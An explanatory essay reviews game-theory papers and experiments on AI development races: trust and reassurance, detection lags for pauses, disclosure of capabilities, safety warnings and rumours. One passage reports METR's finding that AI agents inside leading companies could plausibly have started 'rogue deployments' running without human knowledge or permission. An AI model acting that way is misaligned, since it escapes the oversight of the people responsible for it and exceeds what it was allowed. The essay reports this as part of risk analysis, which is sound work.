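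The outcome also depends on whether a state knows what its rival has seen. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, by the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), finds that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict. If A announces that it has seen a forbidden data centre, B can at least work out why A has become hostile. If A keeps the report secret and quietly starts its own programme, B sees the programme but not the reason for it.

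### Gestures that only a peaceful state would make

A state can also try to earn trust by doing something that a greedy state would not. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that this works if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for the sake of cooperation than untrustworthy ones. The gesture has to be risky enough that a greedy state wouldn't copy it, but not so risky that a peaceful state wouldn't dare to make it. Switching off a few old chips would convince nobody that B had stopped training large models, but handing over its best model might be too dangerous for B even if it had stopped.

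Kydd argued that peaceful states can always find a suitable gesture, however suspicious they are. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University in the United States. In random pairs, players chose twice whether to cooperate. "Benign" players earned most when both cooperated, while "hostile" players earned most by not cooperating when their partner did. Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The money at stake in the first round ranged from a fifth of the second-round amount to twice that amount.

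With the payoffs in this experiment, a first-round gesture perfectly separates benign players from hostile ones only within a certain range of stakes. If the chance of a benign partner is one in three, the first round must be worth between two-thirds and two times as much as the second. If it is worth less, hostile players will cooperate in the first round so that they can cheat in the second. If the chance is one in ten, the first round must be worth between 20% and 25% of the second. A suitable gesture always exists, but a very suspicious pair has little room for error in choosing it.

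The students behaved roughly as Kydd's theory predicts, but the effects were much weaker. Benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. Fewer than 60% of the students who cooperated in the first round were benign at the lowest stakes, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. But when initial trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. Governments may well find reassurance harder than the students did, because the experiment left out spies, domestic politics and other complications. But governments can also make many gestures over several years, while the students had only one chance.

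### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each player ran an imaginary company in a race against one other player. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6.

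The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each one that followed. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But the winner could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

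If players made one choice for the whole race, Unsafe would be the better choice at a maximum risk of 10%, whatever the rival did. At the two higher risk levels, the race would be a trust dilemma. Choosing Safe would require 68% confidence that the rival would do the same when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 3% when it is 90%. Players chose Unsafe about as often at 90% (56.4% of the time) as at 60% (55.8%), although the lower required confidence would suggest much more caution at 90%. At 10%, they chose it 64.0% of the time. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the two higher levels, but they didn't find one. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk to affect their choices, but found no sign that it did.

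This may be partly because players could change course during the race. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could win by half a step with a single Unsafe choice. Over nine rounds, this carried a risk of only about 10%, even in the most dangerous version.

The rival's last move better predicted what players did. Players had about 2.4 times higher odds of choosing Unsafe after a rival chose Unsafe than after a rival chose Safe, adjusting for the player's own last move and position in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, and it doesn't prove that one move caused the next. In the kind of analysis they had planned, the effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

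The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round where both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in an analysis that ignored the players' first moves (p = 0.113). If anything, the pattern was reversed after players had chosen Unsafe themselves.

A game like this can't show how a government would respond to suspected cheating. The players saw every move their rival made, so they were reacting to known rather than suspected racing. They had no agreement to break, and an accident harmed only the winner. A government has advisers and spies, may face the same rival for decades, and could lose far more than the £2 at stake in the game. Higher stakes might make it more careful about accidents or more afraid of coming second, but the experiment can't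 show which.

### Language models in the same race

Researchers can't offer people a prize as large as superintelligence, but they can describe one to a language model and run the race thousands of times. This would be useful if the models behaved like people. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the two-player game and compared their choices with those of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

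OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but the rival's last move was much less useful for predicting its choices. When Pham and colleagues measured how much each feature of the race helped to predict the next choice, that move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was the closest model to people, at 51%, though it chose Unsafe far less often. The models' play was also less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people's races covered all eleven while Claude Opus 5's covered only two.

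How the models responded to falling behind depended heavily on the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as more willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. This may be because choosing Unsafe had put it in the lead.

A model may also fail to follow the game. In a separate test, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues didn't give this test to the seven models in the main comparison, some of which may have tracked the race much better. But for every model that received descriptions of cautious and bold executives, going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised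 the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. The outcome of a simulated arms race between governments could therefore depend largely on how the researcher describes their leaders.

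## How quickly a pause or a breach is noticed

Players in the racing experiment saw their rival's move at the end of each round, but AI developers learn about each other from product launches, leaks and spies, sometimes months late. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies what happens when a company is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. In its model, the two sides act and respond over time, whereas in the previous section's models of fear each side chose only once.

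### When each company sees the other stop

Suppose A and B are now AI companies instead of states. Each improves its technology at the same steady speed until it stops for good. A company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either company is still advancing, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The rate of this risk is called the hazard, and a hazard of 10% a year means roughly a one-in-ten chance of disaster in the next year. The hazard depends only on the leader's technology. When both companies have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

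Suppose that a year of progress raises a company's profits by 30% if its rival stands still, and that the yearly risk of losing everything by continuing starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points a year. The company would continue until year 3, when the risk reaches 30% and equals the gain, and would rather stop after that.

It makes sense for A to stop at year 3 even if B is still advancing, because B will stop too once it sees that A has. B is then the only company still creating danger, and it faces the same comparison of 30% with 30%. Either company can therefore end the race by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when both companies see each other perfectly, the race does not continue past year 3 in any equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither company could do better by changing only its own.

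Year 3 is still late, because by then there is a 36% chance that disaster has already struck. If each year of the rival's progress lowers a company's profits by 20%, a year of progress by both raises profits by only 10%. Companies that could bind themselves to a common stopping date would then choose year 1, when the chance of disaster so far is 5%. Without a binding commitment, they wouldn't stop then even if they could see each other clearly, because each would still gain 30% by going on alone, at a risk of only 10%. An enforced halt could therefore stop them earlier than good information alone would.

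The limit comes later if a lead wins customers. Suppose the companies share a market, and a year's lead raises a company's share from 50% to 60%. When the companies are level, pushing ahead is then worth about 50% a year instead of 30%, and the limit is year 5. They may stop earlier and at different times, but in this example the leader won't stop before about year 3.7, when the chance of disaster is 50%.

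### Why each would rather stop second

Now suppose B learns of A's stop only after a random detection lag. Fudenberg and Koh write ω (omega) for the rate at which the news arrives, so the average lag is 1/ω, or three months if ω is 4 a year. The news is always true, but until it comes, B can't tell whether A has stopped. Outsiders had a similar difficulty in August 2026, when Siegler wondered in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) whether a quiet few weeks at the leading companies were a short break or something more.

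Suppose the race has gone past year 3 and the hazard now stays at 40% a year. A company's own progress still adds 30% a year to its profits, its rival's progress still takes away 20%, and both companies discount future profits by 20% a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give the following values, in years of current profit:

| | Average lag of 5 years | Average lag of 1 year | Average lag of 3 months |
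|---|---|---|---|
| **Both race until disaster** | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Stop first** | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| **Stop second, on hearing that the rival has stopped** | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| **Both stop now** | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the average lag is longer than five years, A loses by stopping first. Its profits shrink as B moves ahead, and B may cause the disaster before it hears that A has stopped. If each company expects the other to race until it learns that its rival has stopped, both race forever and disaster is certain. This is the worst equilibrium, but there are others in which both companies stop, even when news is slow.

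In this model, the critical value of ω is rα/(λ − α + β), where r is the discount rate, α the gain from a company's own progress, β the loss from its rival's progress and λ the hazard. Here it is 0.2 × 0.3/(0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2), or 0.2 a year, which means an average lag of five years. This limit is generous, since a race would end in disaster after two and a half years on average. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, the average lag can be up to 15 times as long as the average wait for disaster. Stopping first is worthwhile even if the news will probably come too late, because a company gains so much if its rival follows. Slow news is therefore a fairly weak obstacle for two companies that know each other to be sensible and face a danger this large.

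Faster news creates a different problem, in that both companies may wait for the other to stop first. If news of a pause takes a year on average to arrive, stopping first is worth 3.3 and stopping second is worth 4.6, because the second company gains ground on a rival that has already stopped.

The companies won't wait long to stop if news of a stop travels fast. Each year of joint delay costs a company about 1.5 years of current profit, while the advantage of stopping second falls from 1.3 years of profit with a one-year lag to 0.5 with a three-month lag. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when lags are very short, the companies overshoot the limit by at most an average amount roughly proportional to the lag. In the example, the average overshoot is at most about ten weeks if news takes a week on average, and about five weeks if it takes half a week. Ten more weeks at a hazard of 40% a year add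 at most 8 percentage points of risk. The real delay could be much shorter, but the formula gives no bound for average lags above about eight weeks.

### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

So far, each company has known that the other would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each might never stop, whatever it sees. They call this type of company "crazy", but a company whose leaders didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way.

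There are two ways to end the race. Both companies can stop on a date they have settled in advance, as in an agreed halt. Or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears the news. Each way has its own required confidence, which here concerns whether the rival is willing to stop at all. With the same numbers as before:

| Average detection lag | Confidence needed to stop on an agreed date | Confidence needed to stop first |
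|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 45% | 84% |
| 2.5 years | 51% | 60% |
| 1 year | 66% | 36% |
| 3 months | 87% | 24% |

If two rivals, A and B, can quickly detect whether the other has stopped, it is easier for either to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But quick detection also makes it harder to keep an agreement to stop on a set date. A can keep racing past that date until it has proof that B has stopped. This keeps A from falling behind if B never stops, and if B does stop, it prolongs the danger only by the time A takes to detect it. The shorter that delay, the less harm A does by waiting for proof, and the more it must trust B to stop without it.

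Suppose the average lag is 2.5 years. There are then three zones of trust:

- Below 51% confidence, neither company stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 51% and 60%, both can stop on the agreed date, but they can also race forever, because neither is willing to go first.
- Above 60%, a company would go first if it thought its rival too likely to hold out, so two willing companies are unlikely to race forever. At 80% confidence the chance is at most 14%.

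Improving monitoring can therefore lead companies to race, even if improving it further would let them stop. Suppose two companies are each 50% confident in the other. With a lag of four years, they can stop on an agreed date, which requires only 45% confidence. If better monitoring cuts the lag to 2.5 years, they are not confident enough to stop on an agreed date or for one to stop first, so they race. If the lag falls to one year, 50% is more than enough for one of them to stop first. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, where the hazard is two and a half times as high, the same pattern holds for companies that are only 8% confident in each other.

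The two companies might have raced even with the four-year lag, so the early stop that better monitoring prevents was never guaranteed. And waiting for proof is tempting only if stopping late carries no penalty. If an agreement punished a late stop as a breach, the companies might still stop on the agreed date as monitoring improved. But monitoring can't replace trust entirely. Even if news were instant, a company in this example would need to be at least 20% confident that its rival was willing to stop.

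### Slowing down instead of stopping

Real pauses are rarely permanent. If a company can resume, the limit at year 3 no longer holds, because rivals can threaten to resume. That threat could keep a race going past the limit or lead both companies to stop earlier.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities keep advancing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up (Amodei, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down in this way without a government forcing them. In their model, each company can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady fraction of full speed. There is no danger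 while the leading company stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both companies face a hazard that continues, even if they pause, until the threshold catches up.

Suppose the threshold moves at half speed, profits respond to progress as before, and both companies are level with the threshold. A company that slows to half speed gives up 15% a year in profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gets 10% back, because the rival's progress does it less harm. Slowing together therefore costs each company 5% a year, and slowing alone costs 15%. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, these two figures settle the outcome:

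| Hazard above the threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% a year | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 15% a year | Keeping pace with safety, but not perpetual racing |

The middle range is a trust dilemma. Below 5%, both companies prefer the race, because the model counts only their own profits and not harm to everyone else. Companies that cared about such harm would slow down at lower hazards.

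No row of the table is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company sees the other's breach at once and can match it before the other builds up a lead. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, the companies can go on keeping pace whenever both prefer that to a race. Each needs only to threaten to race forever after any breach, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but here a cheat gets no head start.

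Restraint is easier when safety work moves faster, because the companies give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If the threshold moved at 80% of full speed, the two limits would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. Starting late has the opposite effect. If the hazard is 10% a year and both companies are already more than about 1.2 years of full-speed progress beyond the threshold, safety work would need over 2.3 years to catch up, and they would rather race than wait in danger for that long. The same companies would have kept pace if they had started at the threshold.

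### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies usually build and use a model privately before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between this private stage and release. They assume that a company sees its rival's released models but not its internal ones, and that a model brings neither profit nor danger until its release. If company A secretly races while company B keeps to a slower pace, B notices nothing until A releases the first model it developed by racing. B may then race too, but it never recovers the progress it lost during the lag.

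A longer lag allows a larger secret lead, so restraint can last only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers, the longest lag that restraint can survive is about eight months if the hazard is 6% a year, 2.2 years if it is 8%, and four years if it is 10%. Restraint fails whatever the lag if the hazard is below 5%, and can last whatever the lag if it is above 15%, because the danger then outweighs any lead.

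Actual lags seem to be shorter than this. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues put them at weeks or months in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, and note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If the theoretical model's other assumptions were right, a six-week lag would tempt only companies that barely preferred restraint to a race.

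But an internal model can be valuable before its release. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding product Codex, called the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. According to the post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), productivity rose so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hidden lead grows at a constant rate. If a hidden AI model also speeds up work on its successor, a short lag could conceal a much larger lead.

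AI models can also be dangerous before their release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR, which evaluates AI models, didn't think the agents could have made these hard to shut down. A company that recognises this danger in a model it is hiding has a stronger reason for restraint. Its rivals face the danger too, but can't respond to it because they don't know about the model.

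The delay before rivals notice a pause or a breach may grow. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 10 of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 4 expected companies to release them. The researchers thought that commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting would work against secrecy. There is some evidence of such openness. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed an internal model stronger than its best public one, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. A rival can learn from such reports that a stronger model exists, but cannot reliably judge from them how far ahead its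 owner is.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company can use a model in its daily work without having to report it, because rules often exempt research and the line between research and deployment is vague.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal work. Amodei made the same proposal, committed Anthropic to it, and reported in November that evaluators had begun work there (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot meant to assess risk, but a rival that wanted to know who was ahead would have learned little from the pilot. METR published its findings in May, two months after the assessment ended. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and any of them could have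 withdrawn without the public knowing. Evaluators working at a company all year could report faster, but they would need permission to tell competitors about its progress.

### Unequal rivals, disputed dangers and governments

Both papers model two players of equal ability. In practice, there are several leading companies, and the two leading countries are not equally capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

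The limit in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more companies if each immediately sees when the others stop. Doubt is a bigger problem, because a company that is 90% confident in each of five rivals can be only 59% confident in all of them if their motives are unrelated.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* allows one company to start ahead. When the two companies keep pace with safety, the leader slows down and the follower races until it catches up. If the gap were seven months of full-speed progress and safety moved at half that speed, the leader would lose its entire lead in 14 months. Companies may accept that for later profits. It is hard to imagine the US government accepting it while its treasury secretary says that nothing else would matter if China won.

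The companies in both papers also know the hazard and agree on it. If they disagreed, the less worried company would decide when both stop, even if each could see everything the other did. In the first example, A thinks the hazard rises by 10 percentage points a year. If B thinks it rises by only 5, B will race until year 6. A would like both to stop at year 3, but it gains nothing by stopping alone, because B's technology determines the danger. A therefore races until year 6 as well. If A was right about the hazard, the chance of disaster by then is 83%.

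The hazard may not depend only on how advanced the technology is. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers work, and rejects the idea that building AI carries a set probability of disaster. If so, a company might make the world safer by advancing carefully while its rival advances carelessly, a possibility neither paper allows for. The safety threshold is equally hard to observe. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies said that the world lacks the tools to slow progress deliberately across the industry.

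*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when both companies stop. The advice could also reverse if the danger instead continued at the level they had reached. Fudenberg and Koh note that a severe but constant hazard would then give the companies no reason to stop, since stopping wouldn't reduce it. Raising the hazard at every level would prolong the race, because the companies would have less of a future to protect.

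Neither paper models attacks by one player on another. If attacks were possible, faster detection could be dangerous as well as useful, because a government that learned early of a rival's breach could bomb or sabotage the project instead of matching it. Fear of an attack might deter the rival from a breach or lead it to hide its work better. Cooperation was much harder to reach in Root's model, which allows sabotage.

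Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but governments differ from companies in ways that affect the detection lag. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is difficult between sovereign states. A company must also release its models eventually to earn money from them, and its rivals then learn what it has built. A military laboratory has no such need, so it could keep a model secret for years and still gain from it, or reveal it only by using it.

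## What rivals infer from warnings, silence and rumours

A government can seldom look inside a rival's laboratory, so it has to infer from announcements, leaks and gossip how capable the rival's AI is and whether the rival is keeping to the restriction. The same news often bears on both questions, and it can be reassuring about one but alarming about the other.

In another case involving A and B, the payoffs mean that A needs 67% confidence that B is complying for its own compliance to be worthwhile. A is 80% confident. Inspectors then report that B has obeyed every rule, and A's confidence rises to 95%. But their report also shows that B's best lawful model is only weeks behind A's, when A had thought it was a year behind. When rivals are nearly equal, speed can decide who wins, so racing in secret now looks more rewarding to A. If the payoff from racing alone rises from 8 to 9.9, the required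 confidence rises to 98%, and A has a reason to cheat even though it trusts B more than before.

Bad news about compliance can also be fairly harmless. Suppose A's confidence that B is complying falls to 40% because A detects signs of a secret programme, but the programme looks too backward to catch up for years. A would then lose little by holding back while B cheated. If A's payoff in that case rose from 0 to 3, A would need only 33% confidence and could keep the agreement.

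### Rivals who know where they stand

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how the danger of a race changes when competitors know more about each other's capability. In its model, each team has a fixed capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. Each team chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causes a disaster.

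A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, µ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
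| **Enmity 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 1, µ = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **Enmity 0.5, µ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, µ = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition. A team that doesn't even know its own capability thinks it has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety a little would improve that chance only slightly. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies can now compare their models on public tests, so the other two columns are probably more relevant.

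The third row shows why knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when that capability is below 2, half the maximum. The more capable team always wins in this case, so the winner has cut safety only if both teams are in the lower half, which happens one time in four. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is less than 1 point behind, because the rival could otherwise overtake it by being reckless. The leader therefore cuts safety in 44% of cases, and the average cut is deeper.

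Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information", but openness is safer when one team is far enough ahead. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, a leader that can see it is more than half a point ahead takes no risks, while a team that can't see its rival always takes some, however capable it is.

### What luck changes

The model assumes that the team with the highest score wins for certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the model but adds luck. The chance that a state with a lead of *k* points wins is 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 95% chance if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, any lead is enough to win, as in the earlier model.

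Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, except in a highly decisive race between bitter rivals. In the case they plot, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous when *m* is above 6.

Luck makes this difference because, when capabilities are public, the danger comes from close rivals fighting over a tiny lead. If luck can easily outweigh that lead, they have much less reason to cut safety, and both quickly restore their precautions. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mostly from weak states trying to make up for their weakness, and a little luck hardly changes their calculations. Public knowledge also lets states see when they are far apart, in which case they compete less. The two papers therefore agree about very decisive races between enemies but disagree about how far that result applies to other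 races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive at the start, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive once the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it sharply increased spending. If AI follows the same course, disclosing capabilities might calm rivals early in a race and alarm them near the end.

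Their other historical cases also fit the model. President Eisenhower gave America's satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to do the same. But these are illustrations chosen to match the model's predictions, and South Africa's rivals may have had other reasons not to race.

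Neither model includes an agreement that anyone could breach, but their results suggest that an inspector under an agreed halt should reveal as little as possible beyond whether each side has kept to the limit, at least when the rivals are close and hostile. The inspectors in the opening example caused trouble only because they also reported how good B's lawful model was.

### A warning that hints at progress

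Companies sometimes reveal their capabilities when they warn of a danger. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders repair the flaws. The warning alerted defenders, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

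*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a warning that proves a danger exists but does not directly reveal the progress of the laboratory that issued it. A competitor can still infer that the laboratory is more likely to be advanced, because advanced laboratories are more likely to come across dangerous capabilities. In Ding's numerical example, one laboratory in five finds such a danger. Of those that do, 70% have reached an advanced stage, compared with 10% of the rest.

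The competitor then decides whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up. Speeding up brings it 10 if the other laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. The cost is 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real, because haste then makes an accident more likely. After a warning, the competitor should therefore speed up only if it is at least 60% sure that the other laboratory is advanced. In general, the threshold is

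u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L),

where c is the ordinary cost of speeding up, h is the extra cost when the danger is real, and v_H and v_L are the gains from speeding up against an advanced laboratory and a less advanced one. Voluntary warnings sometimes cause a competitor to speed up if the share of advanced laboratories among all those that find the danger is above u, and never do otherwise. In the example, proof of the danger raises the threshold from 30% to 60%, which makes the competitor more cautious. But the 70% share is higher still.

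Laboratories can also stay silent, and advanced ones have more reason to. An advanced laboratory has a valuable lead to protect, so it loses 3 if the competitor speeds up, while a less advanced one loses only 1. Suppose that issuing a warning is worth 4 to a laboratory, before subtracting a preparation cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12. If the competitor always sped up after a warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that only 44% of warnings would come from them, and speeding up would be a mistake. If the competitor never sped up, 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and it would be missing an opportunity.

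The competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings. Of the laboratories that have found a danger, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others issue a warning. The rest can hide the danger by staying silent. Most silent laboratories have found nothing, so the competitor never speeds up in response to silence.

### Paying for warnings

A government that wants more warnings might reward laboratories for issuing them. In the same example, a warning lowers the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points, because defenders act on it, and a competitor that speeds up adds 4 points. Ding's formulas give these results for different subsidies:

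| Subsidy per warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Competitor speeds up after a warning | Change in overall accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.02 |
| **1.7** | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.04 |
| **3.25** | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.02 |
| **6.25** | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.08 |

The subsidy persuades more laboratories of both kinds to issue warnings. If the competitor didn't react, a larger share of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and each warning would be a stronger sign of progress. But the competitor responds by speeding up more often, which frightens some advanced laboratories back into silence and keeps their share of warnings at exactly 60% in the first three rows. An official who checked only the number and quality of warnings would think the subsidy was working well and might not notice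 that it was also intensifying the race.

If a laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings always reduce that risk, because the laboratory wouldn't issue one that it expected to do more harm than good. Publicity weakens this guarantee in the same way as a subsidy, by giving the laboratory another reason to warn, so it matters whether "fear-based marketing" is a fair description of these warnings.

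The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.16 points, if laboratories receiving the subsidy of 3.25 can also report confidentially to a smaller group of defenders. These defenders can lower the risk by 2 points instead of 3. The competitor then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and nearly a third of the laboratories that have found a danger report it.

A law that required every laboratory to publish the dangers it found would stop advanced laboratories from hiding them. But 70% of the warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and the competitor would speed up after every warning. With the same numbers, the law would raise the accident risk by 0.2 points. If the laboratories had to send the same reports privately to all the defenders, and nothing leaked, the risk would fall by 0.6 points. A transparency rule could therefore accelerate a race even if everyone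 obeyed it, although it might also change which dangers laboratories look for.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Ding notes that OpenAI expanded a programme giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools soon after Anthropic's announcement, but the programme had existed since February, and public records don't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic had also published test results for its AI model, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone. The theoretical model also assumes that the competitor can still catch up. If it couldn't, a sign of the leader's progress would be more likely to discourage it.

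### How much a rumour should count

A rumour of a breach is weaker evidence than a documented warning, but it may be all that A has. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is secretly breaching their halt. Suppose also that a rumour would reach A in 80% of cases where B is cheating and in 30% of cases where it isn't.

In 1,000 such situations, B would be cheating in 100, and A would hear a rumour in 80 of them. B would be complying in the other 900, and A would hear a rumour in 270 of those. Of those 350 rumours, 80 (23%) would be true. After hearing a rumour, A should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that B is cheating from 10% to 23%. This way of updating a belief is called Bayes' rule.

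If A needs 80% confidence, the rumour is enough to end its restraint, even though the rumour is more than three times as likely to be false as true. The halt contributes to this if, as in an earlier example, it raised the required confidence from 67% to 80%. At 67%, A could have kept up its restraint despite the rumour.

Silence is also evidence, so if A hears no rumour, its suspicion should fall from 10% to 3%. A state can draw some reassurance from silence only if it has many sources in B, because a state with few sources would hear nothing whether or not B was cheating.

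A second rumour should raise A's suspicion further only if it comes from a separate source. Two independent rumours of this quality would raise it to 44%, but if the second informant merely heard the story from the first, it should stay at 23%. Intelligence agencies often can't tell whether two rumours are independent, because each source hides where its information came from. A story repeated by several newspapers and embassies may look like strong evidence even if it began with one person.

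The risk of a false rumour can undermine an agreement before any rumour spreads. Suppose A and B will each comply only if they are at least 80% confident that the other is complying. B is complying, but it knows there is a 30% chance that A will hear a false rumour that B is cheating and start racing. B can then be at most 70% confident in A, so it won't keep complying. This is true only if A hears rumours privately. If rumours are public, B can see that none is circulating and keep complying until one appears.

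Once a rumour is public, B can also offer evidence about the particular building or project it describes. A may be reluctant to reveal the rumour because that could expose its source.

### The rumour about Navier–Stokes

A rumour about a rival's progress started a large AI project in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts how the company came to solve a problem, with a million-dollar prize, about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down.

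On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard that someone had solved two of these problems. They set a powerful new model, which they had been training since 28 August, to work on all the problems that remained open, along with a few others. When the model solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, they moved more of its agents to Navier–Stokes. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

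OpenAI then offered a joint announcement to the people behind the rumour, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. It learned that they had solved a different version of the Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes. The rumour that two prize problems had been solved was therefore wrong, but OpenAI had solved one of them in response to it.

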